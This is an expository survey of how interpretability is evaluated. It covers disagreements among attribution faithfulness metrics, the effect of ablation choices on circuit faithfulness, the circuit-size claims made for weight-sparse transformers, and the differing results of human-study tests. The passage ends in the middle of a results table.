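Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions. For each one, they use the two highest-scoring features as the rationale. They measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time, removing each feature equally often.

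| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (12, 3, 2, 1) | {1, 2} | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B = (2, 4, 3, 1) | {2, 3} | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C = (2, 1, 4, 3) | {3, 4} | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A has zero infidelity because it lists exactly the four falls in score. B's errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the mean of their squares, is 102/4 = 25.5. B has the best sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone give a score of 7, more than either of the other pairs. C has the best comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score from 20 to 1.

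That last number is also why A does so badly on sufficiency. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 have almost no effect by themselves. Infidelity removes one feature from an otherwise complete input, so it doesn't measure this. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three attributions in exactly opposite orders (Kendall's tau of −1).

The metrics disagree in this example because they evaluate the model on different inputs. Neither noise nor an unusual model explains the disagreement, since the example has no noise and adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

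### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

To find out where such differences come from, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in a common form, which they call a faithfulness functional:

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, and the distribution ν determines which altered inputs the metric compares with the original. The rule ℓ assigns a value to the model's response to each altered input, and A combines these values into one number. For infidelity, ν draws random changes, ℓ is the negative squared forecast error, and A is the average. Comprehensiveness compares the original with only one altered input, from which the rationale has been removed, and ℓ is the fall in the score.

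The eight metrics form three groups.

| Group | What a faithful explanation should achieve | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the important features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support | The important features alone support a high score, or disturbing the rest leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

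The four-feature example has one metric from each group, but metrics in the same group can also disagree. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in the score with each set's total attribution, so it ignores scale. If each set is a single feature, the inflated attribution (120, 30, 20, 10) correlates perfectly with the drops in the example, while B's correlation is about −0.1. Infidelity, where lower is better, reverses the ranking, with about 3,200 for the inflated attribution and 25.5 for B. The inflation is a problem for predicting the new score, but not for finding which feature matters most.

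The functional makes these choices explicit but does not determine which are right. A doctor might read "fever and stiff neck" as a claim that the diagnosis would change without those symptoms, or as a claim that they are enough to justify it. Dependence metrics test the first claim, and retained-support metrics test the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims.

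### Reversals in trained networks

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found a similar conflict in an early study of trained networks, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained one network to sort small photographs into ten categories, then used four methods to make saliency maps (attributions over pixels) for 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which produces similar-looking maps without access to the network.

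They then replaced up to 100 pixels per image in two orders. Replacing the most relevant pixels first tests whether the score depends on them, so if the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. Replacing the least relevant first tests whether the remaining pixels still support the score, so it should hardly fall. The two orders gave opposite rankings. With the most relevant first, the best methods were SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the slope of the output at that pixel. With the least relevant first, gradient × input came last and the edge detector was among the best.

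The metrics also conflicted on individual images. For the SHAP maps, the scores from the two orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. A high score is good in one order but bad in the other, so the maps that looked most faithful in one test tended to look least faithful in the other. A plausible reason is that the model's score for some images drops quickly whichever pixels are replaced.

Tomsett and colleagues traced the reversal between methods to two causes that go beyond a difference in claims. First, they replaced pixels with the average colour of the data set, which removes little information from flat areas of an image and only changes the contrast of its edges. This favours maps that resemble edge detection when the least relevant pixels are replaced first. Second, SHAP and gradient × input give negative numbers to pixels that count against the prediction. Removing those pixels should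 raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score often had little room to rise. The two methods did worse than a random order over all images, but better than one on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was at most 80%.

A metric may also rank methods differently from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistent the rankings are, with 1 for the same ranking on every image and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Some of the inconsistency may be real, since a method could be more faithful on some images than on others. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network. The results show that such metrics can be unreliable, but not how often they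 are.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, to 17 attribution methods on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. With three data sets and three architectures for each kind of data, this made 7,560 combinations. On images, a method that combines a transformer's attention weights with relevance scores came first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

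Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were closer together than random ranks. For three versions of SHAP, they were closer in a large majority of cases. For four other methods, including occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time, they were closer in only about 27% of cases. These figures include metrics of robustness and complexity as well as faithfulness. Disagreement depended strongly on the method but hardly at all on the data set or architecture. Agreement can mean that a method is consistently poor. Kernel SHAP, one of the three versions, had a median rank of 15th on images and never ranked better than eighth on faithfulness.

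### Metrics that resemble the method they score

Occlusion ranked third on region perturbation, a metric that, like occlusion, covers patches of the image, but 15th and 16th on two metrics that delete pixels in small steps. Klein and colleagues attribute this difference to occlusion's similarity to region perturbation and to its assigning scores to whole regions.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found the same effect in tabular data, using 32 data sets and three types of model. They compared Kernel SHAP with feature ablation and LIME. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. One metric, the faithfulness estimate, correlates the attributions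 with the changes in output when features are disturbed, so it works almost exactly like feature ablation. The other, selectivity, removes features in order of importance and tracks the output, and lower values are better.

Pereira and colleagues sorted the models into ten bands by predictive performance. On examples that all three types of model classified correctly, the mean faithfulness estimate ranged across the bands from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, from 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP, and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. Within each band, the three methods' mean selectivity differed by at most about 0.04. Kernel SHAP has the better mean faithfulness estimate than LIME in all ten bands, but LIME has the better mean selectivity in eight. The selectivity gaps in those eight bands are only 0.002 to 0.033, so this disagreement is weaker evidence of a conflict between the metrics than the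 results on images.

According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), LIME's explanations are the best possible on a local form of infidelity, because this is the error LIME minimises when it fits its linear model. Attribution A in the four-feature example scores best on infidelity for much the same reason.

A score can be correct even when the explanation method and the metric share a definition. Feature ablation directly measures what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay the same, so it deserves a high score if that is the question. But the score then shows little more than this overlap, and it isn't evidence that the explanation would pass a different test.

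### Explanations that should score badly

Researchers rarely know which of two good explanations is more faithful, but they can make explanations that are almost certainly bad and check whether a metric scores them poorly. The edge detector is one of these because it ignores the network. It still scores well when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so that metric fails this test of validity, at least when the removed pixels are replaced with the average colour.

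*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with an example in which two metrics disagree about four explanations for a one-sentence film review. LIME's explanation was the best by the fraction of important words that must be removed before the model changes its decision, but the worst by sufficiency. The reverse was true of an explanation made by leaving out one word at a time. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is −0.8. Chan, Kong and Liang also made random explanations by giving every word in a text a random number.

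To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from established methods with random ones. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two networks, BERT (a transformer) and a simpler convolutional network. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the established method the better score.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network |
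|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Fraction of words to change the decision | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Most of the failures in the last row are ties, which count against the metric and make it look far worse than a coin toss. Ties are common because removing one word seldom changes a decision, so both explanations in a pair usually score 0. The metric is too coarse for comparing single explanations, but these figures don't show that it ranks random numbers above real attributions.

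Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little computation. Each needs at most five runs of the model per explanation, compared with an average of 87 for monotonicity. The diagnosticity test is easy, but even comprehensiveness fails it about one time in four. The test also can't resolve a conflict between the two recommended metrics, because they have nearly the same diagnosticity and test different claims.

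A more demanding check uses explanations that get worse by degrees. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, took a logistic regression, for which a correct attribution is each input multiplied by its coefficient. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations so that these no longer belonged to their inputs, and computed three metrics at each stage:

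- The ablation curve disturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's accuracy. It worsened steadily, as it should.
- The prediction gap on important features (PGI) disturbs the top k features and records the change in output. It did not worsen steadily.
- The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with that of the others. It hardly changed until more than half the explanations were in the wrong place.

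Barr and colleagues then used the metrics to rank attribution methods on five data sets and reported "little consensus", but two of the metrics agreed closely. The ablation curve and PGI ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five data sets, and differed only further down the rankings. The outlier was the third metric, the bottleneck distance, which measures how similar an explanation is to the other candidates. If most of the candidates are poor, it will probably rank a poor one highest, as Barr and colleagues point out. The disagreement at the top of the rankings is therefore mostly between two faithfulness metrics and one that doesn't measure faithfulness.

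PGI rankings can also depend on a single setting, k, and no theory determines which k is correct. Many attribution methods compare the input with a reference input, and Barr and colleagues tried several kinds of reference. On a data set of emails, with one type of random disturbance, one kind scored best up to k = 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41.

### Removing features creates unnatural inputs

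A common objection to nearly all these metrics is that they test the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a sentence with half its words missing or a photograph covered in grey dots. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of an important feature.

How a feature is removed affects the results. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, starting with the most relevant pixels, the best method changed from gradient × input to SHAP. Scores under the two replacements correlated at between 0.57 and 0.77, although the metric, the maps and the order of the pixels were the same. In one of Barr and colleagues' comparisons, random explanations ranked above a real attribution when random noise was added to the features.

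One fix is to replace the missing pixels with something plausible. The metric ROAD fills them with noisy estimates based on the rest of the image, and insertion starts with a heavily blurred image and restores pixels to it. Klein and colleagues found that ROAD's rankings were negatively correlated with those of the pixel-deletion metrics it was designed to correct. The older metrics may have mainly measured how strange the altered images were, or ROAD may measure something else, and the correlation alone can't settle which.

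There is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to define the output when only a set S of the features is present. The marginal definition fills in the missing features with reference values, whatever the values of the others:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, x′_rest)].

The conditional definition averages over realistic inputs that match the features in S:

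v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature in Celsius and ignores a second input, the temperature in Fahrenheit. Under the marginal definition, removing Celsius creates an impossible record with two contradictory temperatures, but the output changes, which correctly shows that the model uses Celsius. Under the conditional definition, every record is realistic, but removing Celsius changes nothing because Fahrenheit determines it. A rationale containing only Fahrenheit would even have perfect sufficiency. The conditional definition tests which features carry information about the output, while the marginal one tests which features the model uses. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are the same only when the features are independent, and that conditional averages are hard to estimate.

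Another fix, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the pixels ranked most relevant from all the training images and trains a new network on what is left. Altered images are then normal for the new network, and if the deleted pixels were important, its accuracy should drop. But the new network can learn to use other pixels that carry the same information, just as a retrained sales model could switch to Fahrenheit, so ROAR doesn't directly test what the original network used. It also takes a lot of computation, and it scores an explanation method over a whole data set, not each explanation separately.

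Unnatural inputs threaten the validity of these metrics, but they can't account for all the disagreement. The four-feature example specifies the model's score for every relevant combination, and each of the three metrics still gives a different explanation the best score.

### Comparing models by faithfulness

The rankings so far compare explanations or methods. Ranking models is harder because the scale of a faithfulness score depends on the model, as Edin and colleagues showed with toy models. Scale can also make infidelity and comprehensiveness disagree about which model is better explained. Suppose a second four-feature model gives exactly half the score of the first for every input, and we halve the attributions to match. Attribution B's infidelity falls from 25.5 to 6.4, and C's comprehensiveness falls from 19 to 9.5. The second model now seems better explained according to infidelity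 and worse explained according to comprehensiveness, although each explanation is just as accurate in relative terms. The order of A, B and C within each model doesn't change.

Shanklin and colleagues build this limit into their functional. A formula counts as a translation of an existing metric if it ranks explanations for the same prediction in the same order as that metric, even if its scale and starting point vary with the model and the input.

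Several of the experiments contain similar distortions. Klein and colleagues point out that when an image becomes unrecognisable, the probability of the predicted class approaches 0.5 with two classes and a value near 0 with many. The area under the curve is therefore larger for a two-class task, however good the explanation. Chan and colleagues note that metrics based on changed decisions depend on the model's bias, because removing words is less likely to change a decision if the model already gives that answer for an empty text. In the study by Pereira and colleagues, mean selectivity was mostly between 0.44 and 0.64 but dropped to about 0.3 for all three methods in the highest performance band. Because the drop affected all three methods, it probably reflects the models or their data rather than the explanations.

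Scores for language models' written explanations have the same weakness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations of answers to about 310 commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 36% of the explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 54% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the Llama model, 131 explanations passed only the first metric and 37 passed only the second, so its pass rate is 30 percentage points higher on the first. For GPT-4o mini, the counts were 95 and 63, so its pass rate is 10 points higher on the first. Switching from the second metric to the first therefore raises the Llama model's pass rate by 20 points relative to GPT-4o mini's.

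Edin and colleagues' rescaling removes the problem of scale, but a low score may still only mean that the explanation method suits the model badly. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, and Klein and colleagues had to use different rules for it on convolutional networks and transformers. They think both sets of changes bias the results. Comparing the two architectures with this method would therefore partly compare the rules.

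Even a perfect faithfulness score would not make a model interpretable. A model that gives every input the same output has zero infidelity with an attribution of all zeros. A linear model with thousands of inputs also has zero infidelity when its weights are the attribution, although Lipton would not call it simulatable. Faithfulness is more useful as a condition that explanations must meet before anyone compares models on something else, such as how much a person has to read. Zhang's comparison of pruned and dense networks used faithfulness this way.

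## Does a smaller circuit make a model more interpretable?

A circuit that does a task with twelve components gives researchers less to examine than one with two hundred, so a model with smaller circuits seems more interpretable, provided that the circuits are faithful. Researchers test faithfulness with ablations, and the details of the ablation can change whether a circuit appears faithful.

### Size, sufficiency and necessity

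Researchers treat the network as a graph. Each node is a component, which can be anything from one neuron to a whole layer, and an edge connects two nodes if one passes its output to the other. They can measure a circuit's size by counting its nodes, edges or non-zero weights.

Let m measure how well a model does a task. It is often the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. For a model N and a circuit C,

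sufficiency = m(C alone) / m(N)
necessity = m(N without C) / m(N).

Circuit sufficiency and necessity resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness for input features, but they are measured by ablating parts of the network instead of the input. A good circuit has a sufficiency near 1, because it does the task alone, and a necessity ratio near 0, because the model fails without it.

Small circuits often pass the first test more easily than the second. Korznikov and colleagues searched for circuits of up to 50 neurons for 16 prompts, using the probability of the predicted word as m. Circuits of 20 neurons kept at least 95% of the probability for 14 of the 16 prompts, but removing them cut it to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts, the model can also produce the same word through neurons that a small sufficient circuit leaves out. Sufficiency can also exceed 1, because some neurons outside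 the circuit suppress the right answer.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To test a circuit on its own, a researcher has to replace the activations outside it. Zero ablation sets them to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation copies them from a run on a different prompt.

Suppose a model's score is a × b, where a and b are the activations of two components, and the circuit contains only the first component. On three prompts, b is 4, 3 and −1. We test the circuit on the second prompt, where a = 2 and the full model scores 2 × 3 = 6.

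| Replacement for b | Value of b | Score | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean of the three prompts | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| Resample from the first prompt | 4 | 8 | 133% |
| Resample from the third prompt | −1 | −2 | −33% |

The circuit, the model and the prompt are the same in every row. If b had been 3 on all three prompts, mean and resample ablation would both have given 100%, because they remove only what varies between prompts. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, so it would still have given 0%.

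Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit depended on the ablation method in a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used resample ablation, while researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resample-ablation circuit instead, and adapted two of the methods to score edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

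They also tested a much-studied circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone, the model should predict "Mary". The researchers who found the circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference, using mean ablation of nodes at particular word positions. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every word position than at particular ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%. Averaging the percentage for each prompt also gave a higher score than dividing the average logit differences.

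Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. All the reference prompts call for a name, so mean ablation leaves intact whatever makes the model output a name, and the circuit only has to select the right one. Under zero ablation, the circuit also has to make the model output a name.

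Newer tools still have this problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that a circuit for refusing harmful requests recovered 85% of the model's refusal score when tested by patching (another name for resampling), but under hard ablation it scored below the level for harmless requests.

### A benchmark with two definitions of faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to standardise these tests. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the tasks, the models and the altered prompts used for resampling. It also subtracts a baseline, the score of the model with everything ablated:

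f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark computes f for circuits with ten different shares of the model's edges, k, from 0.1% to 100%. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while CMD (circuit-model distance) is lower for circuits that do it about as well as the full model. Suppose one search method finds circuits with f = 1 at every size, and another finds circuits with f = 1.3 at every size short of the full model. The second method has a better CPR (1.3 against 1) but a worse CMD (0.3 against 0). Mueller and colleagues regard both metrics as valid, because a researcher may want to find only the parts that help with a task, or the whole mechanism, including parts that hinder it.

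In the benchmark results, one method was best on average by both metrics, but two that came close to it on CMD did less well on CPR. Scores also depended on the type of ablation used in the search. On the task with John and Mary, one method's circuits for GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used resample ablation and 0.29 when it used mean ablation, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The benchmark tests circuits with resample ablation, so part of this advantage comes from using the same ablation in the search and the test.

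Despite the split, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. High faithfulness also does not guarantee that a circuit is useful for other purposes. *CircuitKIT* used ten circuit-finding methods to decide which 30% of a Llama model to delete. Methods whose circuits were more faithful under patching tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions (Spearman's rho of −0.78). The test covered only one model, task and random seed, but the correlation is strong enough to make faithfulness a poor guide to safe deletion in that setting.

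### Many circuits for one behaviour

A model can have many circuits for the same task, although the phrase "the model's circuit" implies only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every possible circuit in a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each did the task perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as networks grew to five neurons per layer, although training on several tasks at once reduced it.

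Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the smallest circuit could not single out one explanation, and they question whether a single extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. Their networks are far simpler than language models, so their counts of competing explanations may not carry over, but their results show that many incompatible explanations can all be perfectly sufficient.

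In larger models nobody can check every circuit, so the measured size is only that of the smallest circuit the search found. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on the same image-recognition models. Their own method found circuits about ten times sparser than the best existing method did, at similar accuracy. Changing the search method can therefore change circuit size by about as much as some claimed differences between models.

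A circuit can also vary from one example of a task to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but overlapped heavily between tasks, since they mostly contained the same layers. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but inconsistent across examples. They are also a much smaller fraction of the model, so they would look more interpretable if judged by size alone.

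### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI make the clearest claim that one kind of model is more interpretable because of its circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

Each of their 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they trained an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on, and replaced the activation of each node switched off with its mean over the training data. They took the smallest circuit that reached a loss (prediction error) of 0.15 on the task. A circuit's size is its number of edges, meaning the non-zero weights between the remaining nodes.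 A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes over the tasks. The roughly 16-fold gap between sparse and dense models with equal pretraining loss persisted when they varied the target loss.

Besides measuring the circuits' size, they removed the circuits and left the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. They also analyzed three circuits by hand. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head, which moves information between positions, copies the type to the end of the string.

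Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence of faithfulness than a low loss on the original task, because nobody had used the error to find the circuit.

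In another test, they replaced each node's activation with one of two values to see whether nodes could be described as simply on or off. For a fixed total number of weights, this generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights. Sparser models therefore look more interpretable when judged by circuit size but less interpretable when judged by this test. However, the results were very noisy, and a node with three meaningful levels can still be understandable.

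### Readable circuits that may be unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they did not show what the models were doing:

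- **A nonsense task.** The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued "when leo went to the woods" with "is", and the same sentence about a girl with "when". It was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In one full model, an attention head looked mainly at the name. In the circuit it looked equally at every word, and got the right answer through nodes that respond only to names.
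- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** Drori pruned a model on sentences with a boy and a girl, where the right pronoun matches the first name. A circuit can also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only this shortcut. They failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 there.

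The nonsense task shows the weakness most directly. The pruning method selects circuits that give the right answers, whether or not they match the model, so it can produce a circuit that performs a computation the model never does. Testing whether the circuit's nodes are necessary only partly guards against this. If the model fails without certain nodes, it uses them, but not necessarily in the way the isolated circuit does.

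Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, can also distort measured circuit size. Deleting nodes shrinks the activations, so the layer amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. Zhang found that this amplification can also bias comparisons between models. Without a limit on it, circuits in the dense image model lost more fidelity than those in the most heavily pruned models, which made the pruned models' circuits look smaller.

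Drori's results do not refute the original claim. He used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledged that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, might have been more faithful. In his models, mean ablation needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. He also said that his results were evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. One commenter on his post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but reported that zero ablation had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments. Another suggested an adversarial test, in which an optimiser tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which nodes outside it to ablate. A circuit that depends on deleted nodes cancelling each other out would score badly on this test.

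Other methods can fail in similar ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a circuit-tracing tool can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output.

### The metric behind the claim

Counting edges could favour sparse models automatically. A dense circuit in which ten nodes each connect to ten others has 100 edges. Removing 90% of its weights at random leaves about ten edges but the same number of nodes. This explains the reversal in Zhang's pruned image models, whose circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights but slightly more nodes. Edge counting probably does not explain all of the advantage of weight-sparse training, because Drori counted nodes and still found mostly smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that a model trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them,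 whereas pruning removes weights after the computation is organised.

The circuit search could also favour one kind of model. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their pruning method separately for every model and task, but better methods may still find smaller circuits in dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents.

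The claim therefore depends most on the sufficiency test. In both sparse and dense models, low task loss under mean ablation must be good evidence that a circuit works as the full model does. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. Drori proposed finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. If they did, the evidence for the claim would be much stronger, even if the ratio were no longer 16-fold.

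Circuit size would also have to track how much effort it takes to understand a circuit. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of the three circuits they explained, but they had chosen circuits that looked simple, all from sparse models. This shows that people can understand some small circuits, but not that a circuit 16 times smaller takes 16 times less work.

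## Do different tests on people give the same ranking?

Circuit size matters mainly because people should find small circuits easier to understand. Researchers can test people's understanding directly, and they often treat the results as the standard for other metrics. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, checks an automated score for the latents of SAEs trained on image models against a study with people. Human judgement can serve as a standard only if different tests on people give similar results, or if there is a good reason to prefer one of them.

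The tests measure several kinds of success. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as the probability that a person correctly predicts the model's behaviour with an explanation, minus the probability without one. Debugging utility is the same difference in the probability that a person repairs the model's errors. They also measure how consistently different people interpret the same explanation. Other studies ask people which explanation they prefer, or how much they trust the model.

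### Nine vision models and a two-choice task

Zimmermann and colleagues used their two-choice task to compare nine vision models. Each trial showed two photographs, one that activates a unit strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and people had to pick the strongly activating one. As an explanation of the unit, they saw nine reference images of each kind. A model's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. The study tested 84 randomly selected units from each model, with thirty people judging each unit. Including harder versions of the task, it covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people; 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. The published dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, records each person's choice, confidence and reaction time so that other researchers can fit automated scores to it.

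The models ranged from GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million images with captions. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), scored lower. But the differences were small. With photographs as reference images, every model scored around 80%, and most pairs did not differ significantly. Before the main study, Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a gap of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they found no practically relevant differences.

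### Synthetic images and harder photographs

They also ran the task with synthetic reference images, which a program adjusts until they activate the unit as strongly as possible. This version covers only seven models because they found no sound way to make such images for the two ViTs. People did worse with synthetic images than with photographs on every model, but the gaps between models were clearer. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input (an adversarially robust model) scored significantly higher than the ordinary ResNet-50, and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. Scores also tended to fall as the models' accuracy at classifying photographs rose, but the scores with photographs showed no such trend.

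The photographs give little support for the idea that robust training makes a network more interpretable or that accuracy makes it less so, although someone using only synthetic images might conclude both. One likely reason for the difference is that the synthetic score partly measures how well the image-making program works on each network. Earlier researchers argued that the program produces clearer images for robust networks because it is less likely to find meaningless patterns that activate a unit. The choice of reference images also affected which units within a model looked interpretable. A unit's two scores were moderately correlated in a few models but showed no general trend.

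The high scores with photographs also depended on an easy choice, because the two photographs originally came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images, using less extreme photographs but the same reference images. Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and with synthetic reference images people did little better than guess. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task did not necessarily stay easy. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the less extreme photographs should reflect the same behaviour as the extreme ones. A score of 80% therefore shows that people can recognise what activates a unit most, but is much weaker evidence that they can predict its activation in general.

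### A different chance level for each model

Another weakness of the two-choice task is that people can sometimes answer by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images show corn, a person can guess that the photograph of corn is probably wrong without knowing what the unit detects. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two of the nine models by replacing the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

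In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4, so both models achieved about 57% of the possible improvement. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is also a limited form of understanding, so it isn't obvious that a test should remove its effect completely. The control does show that a three-point lead on the raw scores is weak evidence that one model is more interpretable.

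### Pointing, describing and feeling confident

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two tasks in which people can't find the answer by ruling out a wrong option. They used SAE latents from the final layers of six newer vision transformers, selecting latents that mattered for the model's classification of the same set of photographs. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active. The localizability score is 50 for a click on a region of average activity and at most 100. In the other task, people described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence in the description from 1 to 5. For the plausibility score, a separate vision-language model measures how well the description matches the images that activate the latent. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

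| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
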